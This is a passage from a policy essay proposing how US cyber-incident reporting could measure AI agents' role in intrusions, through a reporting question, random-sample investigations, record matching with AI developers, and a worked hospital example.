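The day before, the White House had told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to share more information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). That will be difficult if the legal protection keeps expiring. A company can send one warning in a month when the law is in force, but it needs to know the protection will last for years before it builds a system to share data every week. CIRCIA's safe harbour doesn't depend on the 2015 law, so reports under its final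 rule would keep their protection if that law lapsed.

### Asking about AI, and asking again

An AI question would repair the loss that occurs when an investigator recognises AI but the report has no place to record it. It could offer these answers:

- We found evidence of an AI agent.
- We found evidence of AI-written tools, but not of an agent.
- We looked and found no evidence of AI.
- We did not look.
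- We looked but could not tell.

Anyone who reported evidence would then rate their confidence as low, medium or high and describe the evidence. The form could leave out whether a chatbot helped with phishing emails and whether someone ordered the agent to attack, because victims can rarely establish either.

A reliable system most needs to separate "we did not look" from "we found no evidence". Suppose that of 1,000 victims who file reports, 50 found evidence of an agent, 150 looked and found none, and 800 did not look. With a form that allowed only "yes" or "no", the share of victims reporting an agent would probably be 5%. Among the victims who looked, it is 25%. That is likely to be too high for victims in general, because people look harder when something seems unusual, but recording the 800 separately at least shows readers how much is missing.

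If the question takes two minutes, answering it in 19,000 reports a year would take victims about 630 hours in total. Lawyers may advise every client to answer that nobody looked, which is safe and often true. The confidence level would help a little, because an investigator could record a suspicion as low confidence without making a firm claim that might later prove false.

Follow-up reports would capture evidence that turns up after the first deadline. CIRCIA requires an update about AI use only if the victim judges the new evidence to be substantial. Asking every victim the AI question again after 60 days would remove that judgment. Companies may resent filling out another form when nothing has changed. NHTSA dropped its scheduled updates in 2025 for this reason and now requires an update only when a company receives new information. A "no change" button would address most of this objection.

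CISA's analysts could also phone the incident responder, as NASA's analysts phone pilots. A ten-minute call in the third week might capture a remark that nobody at the hospital had written down. The victim's lawyer would have to allow the call, which is another reason for the safe harbour to cover it.

### Investigating a random sample

Most victims will never check whether an intruder used AI, and those that do will make mistakes. A reliable reporting system would therefore choose some reports at random and pay for a full investigation of each, whether or not anyone suspects AI.

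Suppose CISA receives 19,000 reports a year, the average implied by its own estimate, and investigates a random sample of 400. Investigators find that an AI agent took part in 100 of them, or 25%. Allowing only for sampling error, the share among all reported intrusions would be between about 21% and 29%, or roughly 3,900 to 5,600 cases. If the next year's sample showed 35%, the share would clearly have risen, but an increase to 30% could still be due to chance.

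The sample would also measure the recognition rate, the share of agent attacks that victims recognise as such. If 30 of the 100 victims attacked by an agent had said so on their own forms, the rate would be about 30%. CISA could use it to correct the answers in the other 18,600 reports, and would have a new rate each year as attackers and investigators improved.

CISA should make the draw within a day or two of receiving a report, before the logs expire. At first, victims would only need to copy their logs and affected disks. Investigators could analyse the copies later, which would matter in a month like October 2026, when responders were turning victims away.

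If each full investigation costs the government an extra $50,000, a sample of 400 a year would cost $20 million. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would cost an average of about $236 million a year, so the sample would add about a twelfth to that.

Companies would object to letting government investigators into their systems while they were still dealing with an intrusion. A voluntary sample would be much less useful, because companies with something to hide would refuse most often. Congress would therefore have to make participation compulsory, and companies would probably accept that only with a strong safe harbour. Even in full investigations, investigators make mistakes, and they would still miss most attackers who had only asked a chatbot for advice.

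These measures would not reveal intrusions that victims haven't noticed. Investigators would have to look for those in organizations that have reported nothing. If they searched 500 such organizations at random and found an intruder in 25, they could estimate that about 5% have an undetected intruder, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. Few organizations would welcome the search, though some might accept it as a free security check.

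### Matching records and publishing totals

Comparing victims' reports with developers' and responders' records would reveal AI use that victims missed. Developers would also learn which attacks had succeeded, and the comparison would show how much the records overlap, which must be known to make capture-recapture estimates.

Developers' records are already partly compatible with CISA's form. Anthropic used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to classify the activity of accounts it banned, though it used version 18 and MITRE has since released two newer versions. Shared technique names aren't enough to match individual cases, because thousands of attackers use the same techniques. CISA would also need details such as the victim's server names, the attacker's internet addresses and the dates.

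These details are sensitive, so the agency could look for matches using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. This would be safer than having companies replace each address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. There are only about 4.3 billion traditional (IPv4) internet addresses, so a computer can quickly hash them all to find out which one produced a given code.

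Privacy groups may still object to AI companies sending customers' records to a government agency. The scheme could exclude ordinary users by covering only accounts that a developer had banned for hacking, though some of those would belong to innocent customers whose keys a hacker had stolen. Matching would also miss attacks that used privately run open-weight models. If matches became rarer, the agency would therefore need the random sample to tell whether AI use in attacks had fallen too.

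The agency should publish its totals every month, with the number of organizations the duty covers and the share of victims that didn't check for AI use. It should give figures by the date of the intrusion as well as the date of the report, and revise them as late reports arrive. When it changes a definition, it should count reports under both the old and new definitions for at least a year so that researchers can connect the two series. This would take some staff time but require no more information from victims.

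Publishing detailed figures could help attackers or identify victims. If the agency announced that investigators recognised one tool in only 10% of cases, criminals would have a reason to choose it. If a state had only one nuclear plant, anyone could identify the victim from a table showing an attack on a nuclear plant in that state. The agency could combine small categories and delay figures about individual tools, but researchers would then have less detailed and less timely data.

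### One hospital under both systems

Suppose a criminal steals a nurse's password at a non-profit hospital in Ohio and, on 1 March, directs a hosted AI agent into the hospital's network. Over four days the agent copies 40,000 patients' records and then encrypts the appointment system. Staff discover the attack on 5 March.

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, the hospital has no duty to tell CISA. Its lawyer hires an incident responder, who remarks on a call that the commands came too fast for a person, but nobody writes this down. The hospital restores its systems from backups, and its logs expire a month later. In early May, just inside HIPAA's 60-day limit, the hospital writes to its patients and notifies the health department, which lists the attack publicly as a "Hacking/IT Incident". The AI developer had banned the attacker's account in March without knowing whether the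 theft had succeeded. In September the developer publishes a report that mentions an unnamed healthcare provider. Official counts include the attack as a health data breach but not as an AI-assisted intrusion.

Under the proposed system, the hospital files a short report on 7 March through a portal that also sends the health department what it needs. The hospital answers the question about AI use by saying that nobody has looked. CISA happens to select the case for its sample the next day, so the hospital copies its logs before they expire. In April, investigators find that the intruder corrected failed commands within seconds on 14 machines at once, and they record with medium confidence that an AI agent was used. CISA then finds the hospital's server names in the developer's records of the banned account. This raises the confidence to high and shows that a person was directing the agent.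 The hospital confirms the finding in its 60-day follow-up, and the revised figures for March include the attack.

CISA would draw only about one case in 48 for the sample. If it hadn't drawn the hospital's report, matching could still have identified the agent from the developer's records. If the criminal had also used an open-weight model, the report would have stayed marked "we did not look", and the attack would have counted only through the estimate from the sample. If the agent had copied the records without encrypting anything, the hospital might never have noticed, and the intrusion would then have been discovered only if investigators had happened to search that hospital.
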